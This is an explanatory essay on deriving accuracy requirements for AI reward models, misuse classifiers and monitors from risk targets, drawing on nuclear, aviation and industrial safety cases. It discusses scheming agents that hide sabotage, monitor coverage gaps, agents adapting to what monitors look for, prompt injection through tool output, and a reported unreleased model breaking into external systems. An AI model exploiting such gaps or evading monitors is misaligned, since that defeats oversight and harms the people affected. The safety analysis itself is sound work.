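# How accurate reward models and monitors must be for an AI safety case to hold

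## What does a safety case ask of a reward model or a monitor?

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, aircraft and railways, and AI companies and government institutes have been drafting them for advanced AI models since about 2024. An AI system usually includes several components meant to limit harm. A reward model scores the system's outputs during training, so that the system learns to produce outputs that score well. A misuse classifier blocks dangerous requests from users, or dangerous answers to them. A monitor checks the actions, outputs or reasoning of the system in use and flags suspected harm. All three make errors, and how many are tolerable depends on how much harm the whole system is allowed to cause. A developer who has set that limit can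 in principle work backwards to the accuracy each component needs.

### Where the practice comes from

Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 requires every nuclear plant to hold a licence, and a standard licence condition is that the operator produces and maintains an adequate safety case. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes how other industries followed, mostly after accidents. An explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 people on the site. A disaster at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive, and from 1984 British regulations required manufacturers to write safety reports on their own plants. The offshore oil industry followed later, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster endorsed the safety case, and Barrell (1992), then head of the British offshore safety regulator, reported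 on progress towards regulations requiring one.

Standards, an older form of regulation, essentially list the evidence a developer must produce, as Rushby observes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), whereas a safety case must also argue that this evidence is enough. British safety case regimes also require operators to identify the safety-critical parts of an installation and define a performance standard for each. Wilkinson describes a performance standard as a statement, in words or numbers, of the performance required of a system, piece of equipment, person or procedure, and sees little gain in writing one for parts that contribute little to reducing the overall risk. A minimum detection rate for an AI monitor would be a performance standard in this sense.

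Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name and basic idea of safety cases but little of the method. In the older industries, the work starts with a search for hazards and continues from early design to decommissioning, while AI safety cases rely on tests run around the time of release. The objection applies most strongly to reward models, because most of their use usually comes before release testing. Part of the gap has technical causes, though. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a large model can do after training it, and that a supplier may update the model outside the control of the company whose safety case depends on it.

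### From a top claim down to evidence

Most AI safety cases use a notation with three elements. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, a record or an analysis that establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim, or smaller claims to a larger one. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes the safety case as a tree, with the top claim at the root and evidence at the leaves.

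Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, built such a tree for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. Trimmed to the branches that lead to a monitor, it looks like this:

- Over the next three months, the coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm.
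  - Harm from people who misuse the agent is rare enough.
  - Harm without human malice is rare enough.
    - Harm from the agent's mistakes is rare enough.
    - Harm from scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues an aim the company did not intend, is rare enough.
      - Physical limits on the robot prevent injury even when its code is bad.
      - Code oversight catches at least a share E of harmful changes before they enter the product.
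        - Evidence: trials in which testers plant harmful changes and count how many the checks catch.

"Unacceptable harm" is defined as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products the agent helps to write.

Every step down the tree needs its own justification. The splits near the top are valid only if each harm scenario belongs to exactly one branch, so RobotCorp assigns a scenario with several causes to the branch of the dominant cause. Safety engineers record doubts about such steps as "defeaters". The defeater here is that nobody has tried this rule on mixed cases. An example would be a user who provokes the agent into sabotage.

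The lowest claim has to be defined carefully. Barrett and colleagues assume an agent that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread one exploit over any number of separate changes. The planned evidence therefore includes exploits that testers split across two to five changes. Catches count only if the checks raise false alarms at a rate the staff can sustain. E applies only to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. After any update, the agent may only propose changes until the company has repeated the validation. None of this evidence exists yet, so the imaginary company is deciding whether to pay for more work and will consider deployment later.

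### The risk in a claim and the confidence in it

Suppose a developer claims that a system will cause serious harm at most once in a hundred years. That figure is a risk, which is how often the harm occurs. Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports the claim. The two are easy to mix up because both can be expressed as probabilities.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use the example of a weather forecaster to distinguish confidence in a claim from a probability stated in the claim. The forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and past records show that such forecasts are wrong one time in twenty. The resulting 95% measures how reliable the forecasting is, and it would still be separate from the forecast's own probability if the forecast were, say, a 70% chance of sun.

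Made-up numbers show how much the second probability can matter. Suppose the developer is 95% confident in the once-in-a-hundred-years claim, and the true rate is once a year if the claim is false. The average rate is then as high as 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595 a year, or about once in 17 years. More than four fifths of that comes from the chance that the claim is wrong. Lowering the claimed rate to once in a thousand years would barely help if the developer were still only 95% confident in the claim.

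A developer can make a weaker claim in order to hold it with more confidence. Few people could be very confident that "the system poses no cyber risk", but a claim that allows for a small, stated probability of harm is easier to support. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argued that anyone who uses a safety case to assess risk also needs a number for the confidence in its claim, because certainty is rarely possible. Much of the doubt comes from limited knowledge, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, expect that expert judgement will still be needed where knowledge is lacking.

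It is disputed whether anyone can produce a trustworthy number for confidence in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no single measurement captures confidence, and they separately assess the positive support for a case, the objections to it and the remaining doubts. Practitioners are more sceptical. In interviews cited by Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 13 of 19 had a negative view of quantitative methods for confidence and one had a positive view. This is a reason for caution about any particular confidence figure, but the probability stated in a claim is still distinct from confidence in the claim. For example, the top claim in RobotCorp's case gives a precise probability of harm, and the case lists among its open defeaters that nobody has assessed confidence in that claim.

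The distinction between a claim and our confidence in it also applies to components such as monitors. A monitor could catch 99% of harmful actions in a test of a hundred cases or a hundred thousand, but the larger test would justify much more confidence in that figure.

### What each component changes

An AI system can do harm through its own actions only if it attempts something harmful and safeguards fail to stop the attempt. The number of harmful actions that get through is therefore the number of attempts multiplied by the share that are not stopped. Errors in a reward model affect the number of attempts, while errors in a monitor affect the share that get through.

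When a reward model scores a fabricated research result above an honest one, the damage comes through training, which makes the system more likely to fabricate in similar situations. The safety case depends on the resulting harmful-action rate, which is how often per task the system attempts a harmful action before any monitor intervenes. Accurate scoring only partly determines this rate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two problems. The reward may fail to match what the developer wants, or the system may fail to follow the intended objective in unfamiliar situations even though the reward is right. A better reward model addresses the first problem directly but helps with the second only indirectly, if at all.

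Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it with false results. The training reward comes from a judged debate between two AI systems, which is more elaborate than a single reward model, but any reward-based case would need an argument with the same structure. The argument is that training has brought the agent close to the best strategy for earning reward, that an agent playing this way makes mistakes in at most a certain fraction of cases, that continued training keeps the error rate from drifting above a set limit during use, and that the deployment can tolerate errors at that limit.

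RobotCorp, by contrast, buys its agent from a supplier, assumes that the agent is misaligned, and does not count good training as evidence of safety. Researchers call this a control argument, meaning that safeguards prevent harm the system could otherwise do. Such a case depends entirely on oversight of the code and physical limits on the robot, so the reward model doesn't have to meet any performance standard. The monitor must be better if the developer can't show that harmful attempts are rare, because the developer must then assume they are frequent.

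Misuse classifiers do a similar job to monitors, but the harmful attempts they look for come from users. The number of attempts therefore depends heavily on who has access to the system and what those people want. In RobotCorp's tree, a misuse classifier would support the branch on human malice, which the company leaves to a separate safety case.

### Counting the errors

Four rates describe how well a monitor or classifier works. The counts below are invented and assume ten million tasks, of which 100, or one in 100,000, are harmful.

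| | Flagged | Seen but not flagged | Never reached the monitor | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful tasks | 72 | 18 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless tasks | 9,000 | 8,990,910 | 999,990 | 9,999,900 |

Coverage is the share of harmful cases that reach the monitor, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. A case can bypass the monitor if, for instance, the system acts through a channel that nobody connected to the monitor. Recall is the share of harmful cases shown to the monitor that it flags, here 72 out of 90, or 80%. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of those cases that it doesn't flag, here 18 out of 90, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases shown to the monitor that it wrongly flags, here 9,000 out of 8,999,910, or about 0.1%.

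Of the 100 harmful tasks, 28 get past this monitor, rather than the 20 that recall alone would suggest, because ten never reached it and it missed a fifth of the other 90. Its false alarm rate looks tiny, but it still produces 125 false alarms for every harmful task flagged, and somebody has to deal with them.

None of this is visible in the most readily quoted figure, accuracy, which is the share of all cases the monitor judges correctly. The monitor in the table gets 9,018 of nine million tasks wrong, so its accuracy is about 99.90%. A monitor that never flags anything would be wrong only about the 90 harmful tasks, so its accuracy would be 99.999%, even though its recall would be zero. Its accuracy is higher because harmless tasks vastly outnumber harmful ones and so account for almost all of the score. A safety case therefore has to state recall, false alarm rate and coverage separately.

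### Working backwards from the limit

RobotCorp's required detection share is still only a symbol, E. Barrett and colleagues plan to derive its value from the portion of the total risk allocated to its branch, but they have not done the calculation. The tolerable error rate in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is also a symbol, ε. Feakins and colleagues count setting such derived requirements among the most significant challenges for AI safety cases, because AI developers mostly lack the established regulations and standards that other industries can start from. Often there is not even an agreed level of acceptable risk to start from. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, the first of which is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds for AI.

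Given a limit on the harm a whole system may cause, the general problem is to work out how low training must bring the harmful-action rate, and what recall, coverage and false alarm rate the monitors and classifiers must then achieve.

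## What risk target does the calculation start from, and how is it divided?

The calculation starts from a risk target, the highest rate or probability of a stated harm that someone is willing to accept from the whole system. A risk budget divides this target into shares, one for each component or failure path. Aircraft makers and operators of nuclear and chemical plants have used numerical targets for decades. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, still mostly describe acceptable risk in words.

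### Numerical targets in older industries

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. The official guidance on the rule, numbered 25.1309, derives this figure from past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours for all systems together. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, so one in a billion is each condition's share of a larger target. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) accordingly applies the figure to a single critical function, such as flight control.

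The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for reactor core damage is one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, and its benchmark for a large early release of radioactive material is one per 100,000 reactor-years. Both serve a goal the commission adopted in 1986, that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. If core damage happened as often as the first benchmark allows, the containment building and emergency systems would have to prevent a large early release nine times out of ten to meet the second.

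IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, has four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
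| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column applies to systems that a plant needs at most once a year, and the right-hand column to those it needs more often or all the time. Higher levels also demand stricter development methods. A monitor with 80% recall misses one harmful case in five, so it would not meet even level 1, which allows at most one failure in ten.

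*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with pass-or-fail rules. A reactor must withstand a sudden loss of coolant combined with the worst single failure of a safety system, and an airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, no matter how unlikely these events are. Aviation doesn't assign failure rates to software. Its standard for airborne software, DO-178, instead prescribes a development process that gets stricter as the consequences of failure get worse.

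### Sharing a target among subsystems

How engineers divide a risk target among a system's parts depends on how failures of those parts lead to harm. If any single failure is enough to cause harm, the chance of harm is at most the sum of the parts' failure probabilities. If harm requires several safeguards to fail together, the chance of harm is the product of their failure probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

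A made-up chemical plant shows both steps. Dangerous pressure builds up in a tank once every ten years, and the operator will accept one explosion in 20,000 years. The emergency shutdown may therefore fail at most once in 2,000 uses, or 5 in 10,000, which puts it in level 3. The shutdown consists of a sensor, a computer and a valve, and it fails if any of them fails. The operator might divide the 5 permitted failures into 1.5 for the sensor, 0.5 for the computer and 3 for the valve, since valves stick more often than computers crash.

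The same arithmetic applies to an AI system. Pressure build-ups correspond to attempted harmful actions, and the shutdown's failure probability corresponds to the share of attempts that the safeguards don't stop. But a plant operator usually has years of records on pressure and valves, while an AI developer may have to estimate the harmful-action rate of a model that is a few weeks old.

To turn a target per hour or per month into a requirement for a monitor, the developer must estimate how much work the system will do. RobotCorp, the imaginary robot maker, accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. If any one harmful action that got through could cause that harm, and the agent did ten million tasks in that time, the chance of such an action getting through could be at most one in 100 billion per task. If the agent did only a thousand tasks, the limit would be one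 in ten million.

### What AI companies and laws specify

Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in words, and it raised the rating from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also said in August that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed. A change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk has doubled or risen a hundredfold, so we can't tell from the ratings how much better a monitor would have to be to reverse it.

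OpenAI has defined how bad a harm must be to count as severe, but not what probability of such a harm is acceptable. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company promised not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until the risks were "sufficiently minimized". In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting these rules after an unreleased model got into external systems during an internal test, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

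In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, monitors should have high recall for known kinds of misbehaviour, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. Someone from another team also writes a dissenting report with an independent assessment of the risk. The article gives no figure for "high recall" and no numerical risk target from which to calculate one.

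On 30 November, OpenAI published a further proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of thresholds, beginning with a check on how well people can monitor a model. The AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or what evidence would pass the check. The thresholds would also measure capability, which Touzet and colleagues stress is only an input to a risk estimate, because harm also depends on who uses a model, for what, and with which safeguards.

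The law has not filled the gap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must explain how they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if it is. They set their own measurable risk tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and add a safety margin for errors in their assessments, later gains in capability, and safeguards that fail or are bypassed. The code doesn't specify how large that margin must be, whereas an aircraft's structure must bear 1.5 times the greatest load its designers expect in service.

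California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they reduce the risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The law doesn't define how probable a risk must be to count as "material", and has no counterpart to the European safety margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers the Californian and European laws with one process and calls the risks under both "systemic".

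### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The developers argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and they cited poor results in tests of these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument that took about four person-months. The reviewers found no numerical target for reducing risk and no estimate of the remaining risk.

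The safety case also lacked other information that a target would need. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant the AI laboratory or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the company had used the case to decide on a deployment or had published it only as research, so the missing target is a flaw in the published argument but doesn't prove that DeepMind deployed a model without one.

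The reviewers conclude that without a risk target, lower-level safety requirements "lack a quantitative anchor". Suppose a test for stealth wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in 50. That is good enough if the developer accepts a one in 20 chance of clearing such a model, but not if the limit is one in 100. Without a limit, the developer can't judge whether one in 50 is good enough. The same is true of requirements for monitors. With everything else fixed, a target ten times stricter cuts the permitted share of unstopped attempts to a tenth, so a developer without a target can defend almost any recall as sufficient.

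A risk budget also needs a list of the ways harm can happen, and the reviewers thought DeepMind's was too short. They pointed to accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. A budget that covered only scheming would allocate no risk to similar mistakes by an AI agent.

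### Formulas for dividing a target

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority fix an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions in which it applies. Statistical tests then put an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is below δ. Their tool for this, gRoMA, examines one category of output at a time. It draws a random set of inputs from the category, makes small random changes to each, estimates how likely such changes are to cause an error, and averages the results.

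To get from categories to the whole system, one has to weight each category by its exposure, which is the share of use that falls into it. If category *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of all tasks and fails with probability δₖ, the requirement is

*w*₁δ₁ + *w*₂δ₂ + … + *w*ₙδₙ ≤ δ.

Here is a made-up budget for an AI agent that may fail in ten tasks per million overall:

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Permitted failures per million tasks of this kind | Contribution to the total |
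|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 90% | 5 | 4.5 |
| Security-related | 9% | 20 | 1.8 |
| With administrator access | 1% | 370 | 3.7 |
| All tasks | 100% | | 10.0 |

Because tasks with administrator access are rare, the budget allows a failure rate on them 74 times as high as on routine tasks. But if these tasks grew to 5% of the total and routine work shrank to 86%, the agent would fail at 24.6 tasks per million, more than twice the limit, even if its failure rate on each type of task stayed the same.

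This sum counts all failures equally, though a failure with administrator access could do far more damage than a routine one. It also inherits a restriction from the tests, because Levy and Perl model failures as natural, random events and exclude deliberate attacks. A certificate of this kind therefore wouldn't cover malicious users or a scheming agent that chooses when to misbehave.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, include severity by defining risk as expected harm, in which each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability and to the damage it would do. CENTRY is a proposed method for tracking the risk of an AI system throughout its use. It splits the total risk *R* among datasets (D), hardware (H) and models (M), and gives each a budget *B*:

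*R* ≈ *R*(D) + *R*(H) + *R*(M), with the requirement that *R*(D) + *R*(H) + *R*(M) ≤ *B*(D) + *B*(H) + *B*(M).

The requirement applies to the totals, so a model could exceed its own budget if the datasets and hardware left enough of theirs unused. This makes the scheme flexible, but no single component has a firm limit. Banerjee and Raju describe the split as operational. They don't claim that the three parts cause harm independently, or that anyone could identify each part's contribution from the system's behaviour alone. Harm from interactions between the parts has to go into one of the three shares. Human oversight and external tools would need components of their own, and so presumably would a separate monitor.

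Expected harm has a drawback as a target, because it treats a one in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 million. People who worry mainly about catastrophes would not accept that the two are equal, and would want a separate limit on the probability of the worst outcomes, like the one in RobotCorp's safety case.

Neither formula determines how large each share should be. Equal shares, as in aviation's 100 failure conditions, are simple but can be wasteful. Suppose that halving a component's risk always doubles its cost, and that one of two components costs four times as much as the other at the same level of risk. The cheapest way to meet a fixed total risk is then to allot two thirds of it to the more expensive component. More generally, if halving risk always doubles cost, each component's share should be proportional to the square root of its cost at a given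 level of risk. By the same logic, a developer who finds reward models much harder to improve than monitors would allow more of the risk to come from the reward model.

### Deriving a specification for one module

Robotics researchers have derived what a single module must do from a limit on the whole system. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) does this for a self-driving system and for a system that detects runway incursions, in which something is on a runway that should be clear. The driving system has three modules that run in sequence. A forecaster predicts how other road users will move and reports how uncertain those predictions are, a planner chooses a path, and a controller follows it.

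The requirement for the whole system is P(*C* > *c*) < α, where *C* is the cost of the system's decision, such as how close it brings the car to a collision, *c* is the highest acceptable cost, and α is the limit on the probability of exceeding it. The researchers treat each part as having a contract, which states what the part guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. They work out the contract that the forecaster must fulfil from the contract for the whole system and the contract for the planner and controller. If the later modules have no known contract, they can infer one from data on the modules' behaviour.

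A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the later modules matter so much. Say the car may make a dangerous decision in at most 1 in 1,000 situations. The planner makes one in 1 of 10,000 situations when the forecast is good and in 1 of 10 when it is bad. If *q* is the share of bad forecasts, the requirement is

0.0001 × (1 − *q*) + 0.1 × *q* ≤ 0.001,

so *q* can be at most about 0.9%. Now suppose the forecaster reports high uncertainty whenever its forecast is bad, and the planner responds by slowing down, so that only 1 in 100 bad forecasts leads to a dangerous decision. The forecaster may then be wrong about 9% of the time. Its permitted error rate has risen tenfold because another module handles its errors better.

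That result is directly relevant to AI monitors, because what happens after a flag also affects how good the monitor has to be. But the method assumes that modules work in sequence and that each always gives the same output for the same input. An AI agent that learns what its monitor looks for and adjusts its behaviour breaks the second assumption.

### Whether to set a number, and who should set it

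Levy and Perl argue for a number, δ, because it separates the value judgement of how much failure to accept from the technical work of measuring failure. A published δ lets anyone repeat the test and check the result. Without one, a developer can decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the test results.

The main argument against a numerical risk target is that it would imply more knowledge than anyone has. AI has little accident history, and its developers can't predict a model's behaviour from a blueprint as aircraft designers can. In its September guidelines, OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A company that has to report a figure below some limit also has a reason to choose assumptions that lower its estimate.

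These objections are strong against claims to have measured a very small risk but weaker against setting a target, because deciding how much risk to accept doesn't require knowing how much there is. A target can also be coarse. Touzet and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts risks into six levels of severity and a series of likelihood bands, each with defined odds. If Anthropic tied "low" to one of these bands, a risk budget could start from the band's upper end.

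There is also disagreement about who should decide. DeepMind has written that whether a harm counts as severe is "the purview of society". Its reviewers replied that until society reaches a consensus, DeepMind has to state which harms its safety case covers. OpenAI's guidelines leave the decision with the company, where research leaders, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto a training run. These people know the systems best, but their company gains from going ahead, and most people exposed to the risk have no say. Touzet and colleagues sketch an alternative in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

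Limits set from outside the company would also ease a problem that OpenAI raised in November, that a company holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors. A regulator would not need to decide how much recall each monitor needs. In aviation, regulators set the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, and manufacturers, who know their own designs, work out how reliable each part must be to meet it.

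## How accurate must a monitor or misuse classifier be?

A developer can turn a risk target into a requirement for a monitor by following harmful actions from the attempt to the damage. The calculation needs four quantities: the number of tasks the system does in a year (*N*), the harmful-action rate (*h*), the chance that an unstopped harmful action causes serious harm (*s*), and the share of harmful actions that get past the safeguards (*g*). Their product is the number of serious harms to expect in a year:

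expected harms per year = *N* × *h* × *s* × *g*.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a product of the same form for AI risks in general. They multiply how often a dangerous chain of events starts by the probability that it runs to its end and by the size of the resulting harm. If a developer accepts at most *T* serious harms a year, the share that may get through is

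*g* ≤ *T* ÷ (*N* × *h* × *s*).

### An invented deployment

In this invented example, a company's AI agent does 10 million tasks a year and attempts a harmful action in one of every 100,000, or 100 times a year. Each attempt that gets through has a 1 in 100 chance of causing serious harm, so without safeguards the company should expect one serious harm a year. It will accept one per century, so at most 1% of the attempts may get through, or one a year on average.

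This requirement is modest by the standard of IEC 61508, at the more reliable end of level 1. The example monitor that let 28 of 100 harmful tasks through would still fall far short of it, allowing a serious harm about every three and a half years.

The share of harmful attempts that can be allowed through is inversely proportional to the number of attempts. If better training cut the harmful-action rate tenfold, the agent would make ten attempts a year and the limit would rise to 10%. If the agent did ten times as many tasks at the original rate, the limit would fall to 0.1%.

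The quantity *s* is easy to get wrong because it applies only to the actions that get through, which may be worse than the average attempt. An agent that sabotages its work might hide the most damaging changes most carefully. If unstopped actions had a 1 in 10 chance of causing serious harm, the company could let only 0.1% through.

### Coverage, recall and response

Stopping a harmful action takes three steps. The action has to reach the monitor, the monitor has to flag it, and a person or an automatic control has to block it in time. Coverage and recall measure the first two steps. The response rate is the share of flagged harmful actions that the last step stops. For the invented deployment,

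coverage × recall × response ≥ 99%.

Each share counts only the cases that survived the step before, so the multiplication holds even if the failures are related.

If the company divides the allowance equally, each step must succeed about 99.67% of the time, or fail on about one harmful action in 300, because 0.9967 cubed is roughly 0.99. If an automatic block never failed, coverage and recall would need to be only 99.5% each. But one weak step can use up the whole allowance. At 95% coverage, five of the 100 harmful actions never reach the monitor, so the company would face a serious harm every 20 years even if recall and response were perfect.

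| Invented deployment | Share that may get through | Needed from each step, with equal shares |
|---|---:|---:|
| As described | 1% | 99.67% |
| Harmful-action rate ten times lower | 10% | 96.55% |
| Ten times as many tasks | 0.1% | 99.97% |

At the lower harmful-action rate, 95% coverage can be enough, but recall and response together would have to stop about 94.7% of the harmful actions that reach the monitor.

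Coverage has failed in practice. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had left out some training and other runs in which models used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The recall of OpenAI's monitors made no difference in that case because none of them covered the model.

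The incident also shows why a developer can't infer its coverage of harmful actions from the share of traffic it monitors. Suppose a company monitors 99.7% of tasks and skips the 0.3% it considers safe. If it has misjudged those tasks and harmful actions are ten times as common in them as in the monitored tasks, about 2.9% of all harmful actions bypass the monitor, nearly three times the total allowance in the invented deployment.

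The response rate depends heavily on timing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a harm window that opens when an agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the harmful goal. In one example, an agent decides at message 25 to send a phishing email, collects the resulting passwords, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 still counts towards ordinary recall, even though the data has already been sent. The paper therefore splits recall into early, timely and late flags and gives credit only for timely ones.

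An early flag that triggers an automatic block can be as good as a timely one in a risk calculation, though it interrupts work that was still harmless. If the flag goes to a human reviewer instead, the reviewer may find nothing wrong yet and let the agent continue.

The windows can be short. The median window in the benchmark is ten messages when a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and two when a malicious instruction arrives inside a tool's output, such as an email the agent reads. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. That may be fast enough for an intrusion that takes a day, but an agent can delete a database in seconds, so a monitor for such actions has to check each one before it runs.

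### What false alarms cost

A monitor could reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so a recall requirement is of little use without a limit on false alarms. At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor in the hypothetical deployment would raise about 100,000 flags a year, or 274 a day. Roughly one in 1,000 of those flags would be correct.

If each flag took ten minutes to check, the company would need about ten full-time reviewers. Each would check about 10,000 flags a year, of which about ten would be real, or one every five weeks. With equal shares, the whole team could wrongly dismiss only one real flag every three years. Reviewers who find nothing in 999 out of 1,000 flags may well stop looking closely, so a high false alarm rate can lower the response rate as well as raise the cost. Blocking flagged tasks automatically would avoid this problem but interrupt 100,000 harmless tasks a year.

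The share of flags that are real depends on how common harm is:

share real = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

The share of a monitor's flags that are real depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for rogue agents, calculates this for a monitor with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false alarm rate. In its test set, 8.1% of cases were harmful and about 60% of the monitor's flags were real. If one case in 100,000 were harmful, about one flag in 5,900 would be real. A test set in which harm is common can therefore make a monitor look far more practical than it would be in use.

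The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per task. A monitor that checks every step of an agent's task has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance at each step is *p* and the steps are independent, a harmless task of *n* steps triggers at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a ten-step task has a 40% chance of a false alarm if the rate is 5% per step. In the invented deployment, a 1% rate per step would interrupt nearly 10% of ten-step tasks, or about 956,000 a year if all tasks were that long. To keep the rate at 1% per task, the monitor would need about 0.1% per step.

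### Where to set the threshold

Most monitors give each case a suspicion score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases and also flags more harmless ones. An invented monitor shows how steep the exchange can be. Its scores for harmless tasks average 0 and those for harmful tasks average 4, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the invented deployment, assuming full coverage, it would perform like this:

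| False alarm rate | Recall | False alarms a year | Harmful actions missed a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 82% | 10,000 | 18 |
| 1% | 95.3% | 100,000 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 99.1% | 500,000 | 0.9 |
| 9.9% | 99.67% | 990,000 | 0.3 |

Going from the second row to the last would catch about four more harmful actions a year but would also raise 890,000 more false alarms. Yet the monitor is excellent by the usual measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Its AUROC is 0.998, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

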